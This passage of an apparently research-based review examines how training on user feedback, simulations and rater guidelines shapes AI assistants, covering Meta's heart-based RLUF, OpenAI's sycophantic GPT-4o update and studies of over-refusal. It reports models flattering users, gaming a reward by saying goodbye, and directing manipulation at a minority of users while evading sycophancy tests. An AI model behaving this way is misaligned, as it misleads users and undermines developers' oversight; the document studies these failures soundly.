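The simulated messages closely matched those of people who eventually paid. Among people who did not pay, 25.1% of real messages showed resistance, but only 13.5% of simulated ones did. These customers considered the purchase in 40.1% of simulated messages, compared with 21.9% of real ones. Telling the simulator that customers could be bored or impatient did not solve the problem, because it then made the eventual buyers too reluctant. An assistant trained on such simulations could learn that sales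 pressure works better than it does.

Simulations can also underestimate how often agents succeed with people. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) compares agents' success with simulated users and with people in the United States. On the hardest tasks, agents never succeeded with simulated users but succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. But on moderately difficult tasks, they succeeded more often with simulated users (60%) than with people (39.0%).

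Consequences that take years are harder still. If each simulation covers N steps, the error in comparing two policies is at most

γ^(N + 1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ).

Without the factor γ^(N + 1), this is the largest possible difference between two policies. Suppose each step is a month and γ is 0.99. Up to 88% of that difference could still come after the first year of simulated outcomes, and up to 30% could come after the first ten years. These are worst cases, since many decisions show their main effects sooner. The tenant may need only a few weeks of hindsight, but a user deciding whether to change careers may need decades.

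Liang and colleagues acknowledge that people with different preferences and attitudes to risk can value the same outcome differently. Someone who leaves a partner on an assistant's advice may feel relieved after a month and regretful after a year, and may never learn how staying would have gone. A simulator's designers would have to choose when to ask and which of these feelings to predict.

Real conversations also suggest that users can approve of an exchange and later regret it. *Who's in Charge?* analyses exchanges that could distort a Claude user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. Users gave these exchanges more thumbs-up ratings than average, but ratings were lower where users had acted and showed regret. Some had sent messages that the assistant drafted and later wrote "it wasn't me". However, regret is an incomplete test of harm, because a user who has adopted a false belief may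 remain pleased with the conversation that produced it.

A developer can avoid some simulation errors by waiting for the next real event. In *OpenClaw-RL* (2026), a model reads the user's next message or a software tool's output, judges whether it shows how the previous step could have been better, and if so writes a hint for training. A reply from the tenant that the lease forbids using the deposit as rent would immediately expose a bad answer. But this method looks only one step ahead, and a satisfied tenant who leaves to write to the landlord provides no correction.

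### Why a clarifying question loses to an answer

Even the next message can change which answer looks better. Suppose 100 tenants ask about a plan for their deposit, and 60 of them have leases that allow it. An assistant that says yes to everyone serves those 60. An assistant that asks what the lease says, then answers correctly, can serve all 100 but needs one more exchange. A rater who sees only the opening replies compares a finished answer with a question that has not yet helped the tenant.

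Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suggest that this way of collecting labels leads raters to prefer complete but presumptuous answers. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, give an example from programming. A user asked for a function to split a text file into words. One reply immediately supplied code that also removed common words, which the user hadn't requested. The other first asked what the user needed. An LLM judge scoring helpfulness preferred the immediate code. A test of correctness gave both replies zero, since the first reply's code was wrong and the second had no code. When the researchers simulated the next two or three exchanges, the question scored much higher, because the user's answer led to a correct program.

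Assistants ask very few clarifying questions. In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) took complete requests from users of a commercial assistant and removed details or obscured the purpose. Seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, asked for the missing information in fewer than 11% of cases. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that models can recognise an ambiguous question when asked to judge it, but otherwise almost always answer it directly. Even the models that asked for clarification most often did so for only about 5% of ambiguous questions.

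These findings suggest that models answer ambiguous questions out of a learned habit, since they can often detect the ambiguity. The findings do not establish that the habit came from raters, because models could also learn it from ordinary example answers, and none of these studies traces it to particular labels.

### Scoring an answer by the conversation it leads to

Zhang, Knox and Choi base the preference label on what happens after the clarifying question. Each judge answers the question according to what they meant by the original request, then sees the model's final reply. The preferred first response is the one that leads the most judges to the answer they expected. If a clarifying question and a direct answer do this for equally many judges, the direct answer is preferred, which discourages needless questions. The researchers simulated the judges, using factual questions for which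 human annotators had supplied one or more acceptable answers.

They tested the method on 1,960 questions, scoring the models' answers against the accepted ones with F1, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Model's behaviour and training | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, trained with a standard reward model | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
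| Always asks, trained on later answers | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Chooses whether to ask, trained on later answers | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

The effect of the labels is clearest when comparing the two sets of models that always ask. Scores were 4 to 6 points higher when questions were judged by the answers they led to than with a reward model trained on single replies.

The advantage over direct answers is harder to interpret. Asking a clarifying question raised Llama 2's score from 25.4 to 38.3 even on questions with only one accepted answer, where there was supposedly nothing to clarify. The simulated user knew the correct answer. The researchers removed replies that stated it, but the remaining replies could still contain hints that a real person asking a factual question usually couldn't provide. The models that chose whether to ask were also poor at spotting ambiguity. Llama 2's choices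 matched human labels 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for random choices that answered directly just as often.

Wu and colleagues apply the same idea to longer tasks. Their multiturn-aware reward is

reward of a reply = average score of the whole conversations that could follow it.

A language model with a hidden goal plays the user and continues the conversation for a few exchanges. The score combines task success with an LLM judge's rating of engagement, minus a penalty for length. In simulated tests of the trained model, called CollabLLM, the share of programs that worked rose from 9.3% to 13.0%, and accuracy on difficult mathematics problems rose from 11.0% to 16.5%. Prompting the original model to ask more questions gave 11.0% and 12.5%.

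In a study of CollabLLM, 201 people wrote blog posts, stories or personal statements with an assistant. Compared with the original model, CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time spent by 10.4%. Participants praised questions that made them think of new things, though one complained of having to repeat information. Participants gave these ratings at the end of the session, so the ratings are still first impressions and don't measure later results, such as whether a personal statement impressed an admissions office.

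Rewarding an assistant for asking questions can also make it ask them when a request is already clear, which helps the user little. On another set of questions, CollabLLM asked for clarification in 53% of ambiguous cases, up from 16% for the original model. But the share of clear questions that it answered directly fell from 90% to 72%.

Zhang, Bao and colleagues report a much better balance with a method that compares possible questions at the same point in a conversation. A strong model that can see the missing details proposes several questions, and a simulated user answers them. The method scores each question on the information it obtains immediately and on how well the conversations that follow it turn out, with a penalty for length. The researchers prepare these conversations in advance, then train the assistant to favour the questions that scored higher than the alternatives.

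| Qwen3.5-27B | Asks when the purpose is unclear | Asks when purpose and details are missing | Asks when the request is complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.6% | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| Prompted to ask | 38.4% | 47.2% | 42.8% |
| Imitates the best conversations | 82.0% | 85.6% | 6.4% |
| Trained by comparing questions | 88.4% | 91.2% | 5.2% |

With the prompt, the model asked questions about as often when nothing was missing from the request as when something was. Imitating good conversations produced most of the improvement, and comparing the questions added a little more. Giving credit for later results mattered mainly for the final answers. Without it, the F1 scores for how well the answers covered the user's needs were 0.58 and 0.60 on the two kinds of vague request, instead of 0.64 and 0.67.

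The simulated user always supplied a missing detail when the model asked the right question. Real users may give half an answer, change the subject or refuse, so the researchers consider their results an upper bound. They also fixed the user's preferences in advance, but someone choosing a laptop may discover what matters to them only during the conversation. The habit of asking for clarification transferred only partly to a separate set of ambiguous factual questions, where the trained model asked 16.3% of the time.

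A model also has to use the information it receives. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (2026) tests eight frontier models as agents on tasks that leave some requirements unstated. Their success rates were 53 to 67 percentage points lower than with full instructions, and feedback on the consequences of up to four attempts did not close the gap. Most failures came from poor use of the available evidence rather than from an inability to do the work.

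## Training on the users' own reactions

Users know their own purposes and circumstances, so developers could let them judge the answers to their own requests. Chat products already record suitable reactions, such as a thumbs-up, a heart or an irritated second attempt at the same question, and collecting them costs the developer almost nothing. Meta and OpenAI have both trained on such reactions and described the results.

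### Hearts as a reward

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe RLUF, a method they tested on Meta's AI chatbot. Users could press and hold an answer to add a heart. They did so for about 0.1% of answers, often to end a conversation warmly.

The researchers chose hearts partly because of their link to retention, meaning that a new user was still active 8 to 14 days after their first day. When the share of first-day answers with a heart was ten percentage points higher, the odds of retention were 8% higher, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. This link doesn't show that hearts mark good answers, because people who enjoy the chatbot may both give hearts and come back. Good answers also may not lead to retention, since a tenant who gets a correct answer about a deposit may have no reason to return.

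The researchers trained the reward model on a million answers, 100,000 of which had received a heart, to predict the chance that an answer would receive one. Every answer without a heart counted as a negative example, so a correct answer that a user read and used in silence got the same label as a useless one. The model's average score predicted changes in how often live users gave hearts, with a correlation of 0.95 across ten versions of the chatbot. But the model was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones, and it sometimes penalised justified refusals.

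Han and colleagues combined this model with two others trained on annotators' judgments of helpfulness and safety. They kept the weights on helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3, varied the weight on hearts, and tested each version live on at least a million prompts.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in hearts, live test | – | +9.7% | +28% |
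| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Needless refusals | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase amounts to 28 extra hearts per 100,000 answers. Nobody knows whether the many users who left no reaction also preferred the new version. The smaller increase is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from under 1% to about 19%.

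Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by 4% for the moderate version and 16% for the aggressive one. Helpfulness rewards have no natural zero, so the differences between them are more informative than the percentages. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 0.25 means annotators would prefer the baseline's answer about 56% of the time. A defender of RLUF could reply that annotators and users want different things, which was the reason for trying the method.

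That reply does not justify the farewells. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart, because users tended to react as they were leaving. The aggressive version learned to end conversations itself, with phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!", and sometimes said goodbye turn after turn when the user's message was unclear. Both versions trained on hearts also ended their answers with a question about half as often as the baseline did.

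The moderate version showed no such repetition, and the researchers consider it a healthy balance. They suggest rewarding hearts in future training only when an answer also scores well on helpfulness. This would limit the damage but rely on annotators to decide when the users' approval counts.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o on 24 April 2025 in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

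OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the problem to several changes involving user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial alone. One of them added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It does not describe that signal or give any weights.

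Changes that look harmless individually can add up. Suppose, as a made-up example, that the primary signal produces a reward tilt of −0.2, which slightly favours correcting a user's false belief, and that each of three changes adds 0.1. If the starting policy agrees with the belief 30% of the time and β = 4, training without the changes would reduce agreement to 16%. With any one change, agreement would still fall to 22%, but with all three it would rise to 39%. A developer who tested each change separately would not see an increase over the starting policy.

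OpenAI's pre-release tests failed to detect the problem for two reasons. Its offline evaluations covered areas such as mathematics, coding and personality, but none of the evaluations used to approve a release tracked sycophancy. Its A/B tests, which gave the new version to a small number of users, relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices and usage. A model that has learned to earn thumbs-up ratings should do well on such a test, so the result added little independent evidence.

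According to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a reprint of a New York Times report, users preferred this version's answers and were more likely to return to it daily. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, though none had explicitly flagged sycophancy. The company released the update because the users who tried it had liked it.

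By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. Fortune (2025) reported that users had by then flooded social media with examples and complaints. The users who had helped cause the fault also helped expose it. Someone may enjoy one flattering answer but grow suspicious after the tenth, or after seeing strangers receive the same praise.

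In its first, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. In the second, it promised to test for sycophancy before each release, offer interested users an early trial, and give more attention to hands-on testers. It also committed to blocking a release over issues such as deception or personality, even when A/B tests look good.

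These accounts are OpenAI's early diagnosis of its own mistake. The company did not report a comparison with the same update without the thumbs reward, so it is unclear how much that reward contributed. Long-term satisfaction is also an ambiguous goal. A developer who measures it by how often people return could reward the same warmth that Meta's hearts did.

Later events suggest that OpenAI became more willing to displease some users. Fortune (2026) reported that the company would retire GPT-4o on 13 February 2026 despite protests from people attached to it. About 0.1% of users, perhaps 100,000 people, still chose it each day. They complained that its successor, GPT-5.2, was cold, partly because of added guardrails to detect health concerns and discourage social relationships like those they had formed with GPT-4o. OpenAI did not make clear in either of its accounts whether thumbs ratings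 remained part of the reward.

### Learning from what users write next

A heart or thumb reaction doesn't explain why the user chose it, but a follow-up message can identify what the model got wrong. Two research groups have tried to learn from such messages in WildChat, a public collection of more than a million conversations with ChatGPT.

The groups disagree about how much feedback users' follow-up messages contain. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WILDREWARD*, sampled 10,000 of these messages and found that about 82% carried no explicit feedback, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, classified about 36% of follow-ups as new attempts at the same request with some added feedback. They count merely clarifying the request as feedback, which probably explains most of the difference.

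Jin and colleagues call their method reinforcement learning from human interaction (RLHI). When a user asked for a better answer, a model rewrote the old one based on the user's message. The researchers then used the rewrite as the preferred answer in training. The model also received a summary of the user's tastes, drawn from earlier conversations.

An LLM judge compared the trained model's answers with ChatGPT's original answers, taking the user's history into account. The model's win rate rose from 31.3% to 54.9%. In a control experiment, the model wrote new answers without seeing the old answer or the user's complaint, and its win rate still reached 47.3%. About two-thirds of the improvement therefore did not depend on the complaint. Ten people also preferred the trained model's answers to the untrained model's 72.6% of the time, but they were judging other people's conversations.

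The messages were also too noisy to use directly. Training on unfiltered rewrites improved the overall result by only 2.5 points, compared with 23.4 after filtering. One of the filters dropped any rewrite that an existing reward model scored below the original answer, so a user's complaint affected training only if the rewrite passed that check.

Peng and colleagues used follow-ups to train a reward model, WildReward, on 186,000 answers labelled with four levels of satisfaction. It did especially well on a test in which the wrong answer has the more attractive style. The larger version chose the right answer 69.7% of the time, compared with 62.8% for the best of eight conventional reward models. The researchers suggest that users complain about answers that are long but wrong. If so, complaints contain information about correctness that a quick rating can miss.

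Peng and colleagues corrected 572 labels, about 0.3% of the data, where users had objected to a justified refusal. With this correction, the smaller version of WildReward scored a proper refusal above an unsafe answer 90.4% of the time, up from 28.5%. But it scored a helpful answer to a harmless request above a needless refusal only 72.0% of the time, down from 97.0%.

Positive labels are harder to get, because few people write back to say thank you. Peng and colleagues therefore counted a relevant follow-up question as a sign of satisfaction. This is often reasonable, but it can favour a misleading answer. If the assistant wrongly tells the baker that her shop will break even, and she then asks which oven to buy, her question would count as a sign of satisfaction with that answer.

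### Whether users' ratings track their outcomes

User ratings would be a sound training target if people gave higher ratings to assistants that left them better off. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested this with four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. They told one to judge claims on their merits, one to be mildly sycophantic, and one to be strongly sycophantic, and gave the baseline no special instructions. All four did about equally well on ordinary knowledge questions but differed greatly when a simulated user kept insisting on a wrong answer.

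In the first of two studies, 200 people discussed three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard. In the second, 198 people each drafted two emails, asked the assistant for feedback and revised their drafts. An LLM judge scored the emails from 0 to 5.

| Version | Correct after repeated challenges | Discussions that changed the person's opinion | Discussions that lowered confidence | Gain in email score |
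|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | 36.1% | 13.9% | 0.34 |
| Baseline | 59.6% | 37.7% | 3.6% | 0.29 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | 35.7% | 7.0% | 0.32 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | 38.9% | 9.7% | 0.24 |

People who discussed policy with the objective version rated it 3.66 out of 5 for respect on average, compared with 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic version. It also scored lower than the baseline on satisfaction (3.76 against 4.41) and trust (3.73 against 4.26). But the researchers found no significant difference between versions in how often people changed their opinions or in the quality of their final emails.

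Naveed and Fain measured accuracy on test questions but approval in policy discussions, which had no correct answers, so their study does not show that people preferred wrong answers. Their instructions also changed the assistant's tone, so people may have rated the objective version lower because it sounded cold. The emails were easy enough that better feedback may not have been able to help much.

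In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) report a more reassuring result. Each of their 1,510 participants completed ten of 30 tasks, such as investing money, sharing it with a stranger or estimating a tax bill. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then made some decisions alone and others after talking to a chatbot, which was either ordinary or instructed to be more sycophantic.

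The ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to mention an argument if the argument supported the participant's leaning. Even so, it brought the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations compared with no conversation. In a separate survey of 249 researchers, 82.3% had predicted that it would push those choices apart. On tasks with a correct answer, talking to it improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations.

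Participants' choices converged less with the more sycophantic chatbot, but they did not end up significantly further apart than with no chatbot. Participants also found this version less useful and less enjoyable. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect a chatbot to take their side and adjust for this, while still learning from the facts it mentions. Consistent with this, people who used AI at least weekly moved further from their initial leanings than less frequent users did.

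People may find it harder to make this allowance when the question concerns their own conduct. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 800 people discussed a real conflict from their past with an assistant. Half of the assistants were sycophantic, endorsing people's actions about as often as commercial models do, and the other half endorsed them much less often. On seven-point scales, people who talked to a sycophantic assistant felt about one point more in the right and were half a point less willing to repair the relationship, but they rated its answers 9% higher in quality and trusted it more. The version published in *Science* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) covers three experiments with 2,405 participants and reports a similar effect on willingness to make amends.

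These experiments measured intentions, and nobody checked whether the relationships ended up better or worse. Some participants may have been right not to apologise. As Conlon and Schwardmann point out, the experiments also used a deliberately unsycophantic assistant as the comparison, so they do not show how people would have felt without any assistant.

The three sets of results are compatible if users like roughly the amount of agreement they already get. In Naveed and Fain's study, less agreement than usual lowered ratings, but more did not raise them. Conlon and Schwardmann found that extra agreement made the chatbot slightly less popular. Training on ratings might then keep sycophancy near its present level, and a developer who tried to reduce it might get lower ratings. The damage would vary by subject, because an agreeable assistant can still give the right figure on a tax question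 but has heard only one side of a quarrel.

### Minorities hidden by the average

Average ratings can hide serious harm to a few people. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained small models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Even when only 2% of these users rewarded harmful behaviour, the models learned it and directed it mostly at those users, while behaving appropriately with everyone else. Common tests for sycophancy often failed to detect the change. Extra safety training and filtering helped in some settings and backfired in others.

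The researchers acknowledge that their simulated ratings do not represent users in general, so the experiment cannot show how often this happens in real products. But an A/B test that averages over all users would be a poor way to detect it.

Users' ratings and the reward models that developers train seem to differ in how they treat distorting answers. *Who's in Charge?* reports that Claude users gave above-average ratings to potentially distorting exchanges in real conversations. It also describes a test of a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. The researchers wrote 360 requests designed to elicit distorting answers and had the reward model choose among up to 32 answers to each. Giving the model more answers to choose from did not substantially change the share of distorting answers it selected.

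This reward model was therefore more neutral than the raw ratings suggest, but it offered no protection. The comparison is loose because users rated whole conversations and never saw an alternative answer. Still, it fits OpenAI's account that an existing reward restrained sycophancy until user ratings weakened that reward's influence.

### Which gaps the user's label closes

Replacing the rater with the user affects each source of error differently:

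| Source of error in a hired rater's label | Effect of using the user's reaction instead |
|---|---|
| The rater does not know the user's purpose or circumstances | Largely removes it, when the user reacts |
| The rater does not know the subject | Often makes it worse, since many people ask because they don't know |
| The rater cannot see the work behind an answer | Leaves it, unless the product shows the user more |
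| The rater favours agreement | May make it worse, since the belief or the conduct is the user's own |
| The rater judges before the consequences | Leaves it, unless the user reports back later |
| The rater overlooks harm to other people | Often makes it worse, since users object to justified refusals |

The first row is a real gain because only the tenant can tell whether an answer addresses their actual problem, and a follow-up message can convey this in detail. But the tenant may give a thumbs-up to the confident letter before checking the lease. The baker may also give a heart to the answer that praises her plan, even though she has every figure she needs to find the $1,000 shortfall.

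## Guidelines that tell raters what serves the user

When a developer asks raters only which answer they like, each rater decides what counts as better. The developer can decide part of this in advance by writing guidelines. These might tell raters to put accuracy above tone, or to reward an answer that warns the user about something they have overlooked. On those points, raters apply the developer's view of the user's interest instead of their own taste.

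Developers give human raters, LLM judges and the model itself written guidelines on what serves the user. Guidelines for raters and judges affect the model only through the labels, so their effect depends on how the rater or judge interprets them.

### Instructions for raters and judges

Anthropic gave the crowdworkers who labelled HH-RLHF very little guidance. It largely let them "use their own intuitions" about what was helpful or harmful, according to its explanation quoted in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025). Anthropic hoped that varied data and the wisdom of the crowd would be about as valuable as a smaller dataset with more checking. Two workers could therefore disagree about whether reassuring or correcting a user was more helpful, and both would have followed the instructions.

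OpenAI gave InstructGPT's contractors more guidance, including an instruction to reward epistemic humility, which means admitting the limits of what one knows. This instruction seems to have made the trained model hedge too much. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that the model sometimes answered a simple question by saying that there was no one answer and listing several, even when the context made one answer fairly clear. The researchers suspect that the contractors tended to reward hedging and that the reward model learned this from them.

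They did not test that explanation, but it is plausible. Anyone can spot a hedge at a glance, but only someone who knows the subject can judge whether the doubt is justified. A rater in a hurry may therefore apply the instruction to every answer that sounds humble. That would help the tenant, whose answer depends on the lease, but not someone who asks how many days March has.

Constitutional AI gives written principles to an LLM judge instead. In the early version that Buyl and colleagues describe, the model drew one principle from the list each time it compared two answers, so it never had to rank the principles. But the list still implies a ranking. If the model draws every principle equally often, a concern that appears in three principles gets three times the weight of a concern that appears in one. And if half the principles favour one answer and half favour the other, the labels will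 split evenly and the reward model will score the answers as equal, even though nobody judged them to be.

### What OpenAI tells its models

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI (2025) calls most of that year's version "direct instructions to the model", but *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) names humans as the main audience, including OpenAI's staff, users and policymakers, who can use the text to debate what the model ought to do. OpenAI also trains its models to follow the Spec and tests them against it. The Spec leaves out the details of training, so readers cannot tell from it how OpenAI words the same principles for a rater or an LLM judge.

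A written standard has little effect if the reward favours something else. Before the GPT-4o update of April 2025, the Spec already instructed the model to act like "a firm sounding board" and not "a sponge that doles out praise", according to the technology site The Decoder. OpenAI then added a reward based on users' thumbs ratings and released a model that flattered them.

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a larger revision on 29 October 2026, organised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The revision lets users ask the model to argue from a particular perspective, but the model should not assume they want this merely because it predicts they would like to hear it, as Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains.

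*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage from the spec that comes close to distinguishing approval from informed interest. In it, OpenAI warns equally against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" and one that privately decides what someone "really" wants. OpenAI wants the model to consider how the user might respond to relevant information or to consequences they have overlooked. Its example is an angry email that the sender might later regret. The model can raise that possibility, but it should not treat its prediction of what the user would decide as a decision the user has already made.

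For the baker, this means mentioning the $1,000 shortfall, tidying the plan and leaving the decision about the lease to her. The passage helps less with the patient who asks about a scan but does not want a prognosis, when the prognosis affects which treatment to choose. Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and so teach the model little about difficult cases.

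The revision also tells the model to use past conversations and memories as evidence of what people intend. These could supply some of the facts that raters lack, but models may use them to guess what the user would like to hear. Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a one-paragraph profile of an invented user directly before that user's message and tested 14 models, all released before the revision. Inappropriate agreement rose in every model, by an average of 7.0 percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference.

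Anthropic has written a constitution for its Claude models. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with the Spec's principles and rules of action. A text about character leaves more to the model's judgment, and a rater or judge who applied it would also have to interpret more.

| Text | Who receives it | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF instructions | Crowdworkers | The more helpful answer, by their own idea of helpfulness |
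| InstructGPT instructions | Contractors | Among other things, credit for epistemic humility |
| Constitutional AI principles | An LLM judge | The answer that better fits one principle from a list |
| Model Spec | OpenAI's models, and people who debate their behaviour | Faithfulness to what people intend, within limits OpenAI sets |
| Claude's constitution | Anthropic's Claude models | Good character more than obedience to rules |

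### One request under two guidelines

Suppose a rater compares two answers to the baker, who asked only for better wording. Answer A improves her wording and leaves the figures unchanged. Answer B does the same and adds that, at 50 cakes a month, the shop would fall $1,000 short of the rent.

A rubric that a language model wrote for Bhattacharjee and colleagues tells the rater to "treat the user as the authority on their own situation". The baker did not ask about her finances, so a rater who follows this guideline will probably choose A. Another guideline, which borrows from the Model Spec, tells the rater to consider how the user might respond to information she has overlooked. A rater who follows that one should choose B.

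Suppose the raters, the answers and the facts stay the same and only the guideline changes. If 80% of raters follow whichever guideline they receive, the fitted reward gap is ln(0.8 / 0.2), or about 1.39, in favour of A under one guideline and B under the other. If the starting policy gives each answer half the time and β = 1, the trained policy warns the baker 20% of the time under one guideline and 80% of the time under the other.

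A rater who follows the guideline that favours B still has to check the arithmetic. A third answer might warn her, without any basis, that the ingredients will cost twice what she expects. A rater who has learned to look for overlooked consequences, but has no time to check them, might reward this answer too. Training could then teach the model to invent problems, much as rewarding humility seems to have taught InstructGPT to express unwarranted doubt.

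A good guideline must also separate a warning from a lecture. OpenAI's Model Spec gives the example of a user who wants a business plan for a tobacco company. It approves of an answer that mentions the industry's heavy regulation and supplies the plan, but treats it as a violation to first ask the user to consider ethical questions. Regulation, like the baker's shortfall, affects whether the user's project will succeed, while the ethical questions concern whether the user should pursue it at all. Someone who cares more about future smokers could reasonably want the opposite label, but OpenAI has decided the matter for its raters and models.

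### What raters decide when principles conflict

A longer list of principles would not remove the need for judgment. Buyl and colleagues give the example of a user who feels tired and has trouble concentrating. Under the three principles in this example, an answer should be accurate, refer the user to experts and reduce their anxiety. One answer sends the user to a doctor and mentions depression, diabetes and a brain tumour. Another promises that the user is healthy and needs sleep. Raters who agree on all three principles can still prefer different answers because they may rank the principles differently.

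The researchers call this freedom "alignment discretion" and compare it with the discretion of judges. Judges also have to weigh conflicting principles, but legal precedents develop slowly, case by case, which leaves room for review and correction. A preference label records a choice without the reason for it, and a model trained on such labels can repeat the choice across millions of conversations.

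To measure discretion, the researchers check which of two answers each principle favours, if either. This sorts the pairs into three groups:

- **Consensus:** at least one principle favours an answer, and none favours the other.
- **Conflict:** some principles favour one answer and some the other.
- **Indifference:** no principle favours either answer.

In a consensus, the principles determine the label. The researchers define discretion arbitrariness as the share of consensus pairs in which a judge has a preference and it goes against the principles. Conflicts show how the judge ranks the principles. If accuracy and reassurance conflict in 100 pairs and the judge sides with accuracy in 70, accuracy has a supremacy of 70% over reassurance. The researchers then give each principle a weight, using the same logistic formula that turns choices between answers into rewards.

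Their last measure, discretion discrepancy, is the share of pairs of principles that two judges rank in opposite order, so unrelated rankings would score about 50%.

The researchers applied these measures to the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF and to PKU-SafeRLHF, another safety dataset. They took 21 principles from an earlier project that had asked members of the public what a chatbot should do, and used GPT-4o to judge which answer each principle favoured. The principles conflicted in about 15% to 20% of pairs. The researchers also point out that developers cannot easily eliminate both conflict and indifference. Adding principles leaves fewer pairs where no principle favours either answer, but it probably creates more conflicts. Making principles narrower does the reverse.

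| Judge | Arbitrariness, HH-RLHF | Arbitrariness, PKU | Discrepancy with raters, HH-RLHF | Discrepancy with raters, PKU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 28.9% | 14.4% | – | – |
| Llama 3 reward model | 21.8% | 13.6% | 14.3% | 15.9% |
| Llama 3 policy after RLHF | 67.3% | 50.3% | 71.2% | 51.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.3% | 6.9% | 36.6% | 22.2% |
| GPT-4o | 0.7% | 0.9% | 35.1% | 25.1% |

"Arbitrary" is a harsh word for the human raters' choices. Nobody had given them these 21 principles, and some may have had good reasons that the list leaves out. GPT-4o may also have misapplied a principle, and its own score below 1% means little because it was being compared with itself. Ordinary inconsistency would also account for part of the human figures. If each rater departs from a shared view at random 16% of the time, two raters will agree 73% of the time, which is how often InstructGPT's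 contractors agreed.

In HH-RLHF, raters most often sided with the principles of rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty. They gave low priority to being helpful and protecting free speech. These rankings come from the part of the dataset about avoiding harm, so they suggest that the raters understood their task. The raters did not treat any principle as absolute.

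PKU-SafeRLHF also shows that the priorities implied by raters' labels can depend on what the developer asks. For the same two answers, raters recorded which they preferred overall, which was more helpful, and which was safer. The ranking of principles implied by the overall preference differed from the one implied by helpfulness on 25.6% of pairs of principles, and from the one implied by safety on 32.1%.

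The reward models reproduced the raters' priorities fairly well, which supports the premise that a reward model predicts its raters. The Llama 3 policy did not, and Buyl and colleagues conclude that RLHF may fail to pass those priorities on. But they tested the policy by asking it to choose between two answers, and a small model may be bad at choosing even if it writes in line with the raters' priorities. The Llama 3 model had scored almost as badly before RLHF.

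The 21 principles concern broad matters such as cruelty, democracy and human rights. Most would give no reason to prefer either of the baker's two answers, so the rater has no guidance on whether to reward the warning.

### Rubrics that reward agreement

An LLM judge needs a rubric, and developers can have another model write one. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested whether a rubric for a value that sounds good could teach a model to agree with users who are wrong.

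The researchers started with 3,602 values derived from a study of real conversations between people and AI. They chose 20, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony, because these seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophantic answers. Claude Opus then wrote a rubric for each value. The request did not mention sycophancy, but some of the rubrics defined the value as a form of agreement. The supportiveness rubric rewarded answers that "validate their views" and penalised those that "challenge the user's position". The social harmony rubric favoured answers that avoid contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong".

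Each value also had an opposing rubric that gave priority to its conceptual opposite. The researchers trained a separate copy of Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, on each of the 40 rubrics. For every prompt, the model wrote a group of answers, the judge scored them, and training favoured answers in proportion to

(answer's score − group's average score) / standard deviation of the group's scores.

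Because of the division, a judge's slight bias towards agreement can have a large effect on training when the answers are otherwise about equally good. If the scores differ only by a small bonus for agreement, that bonus determines which answers training favours.

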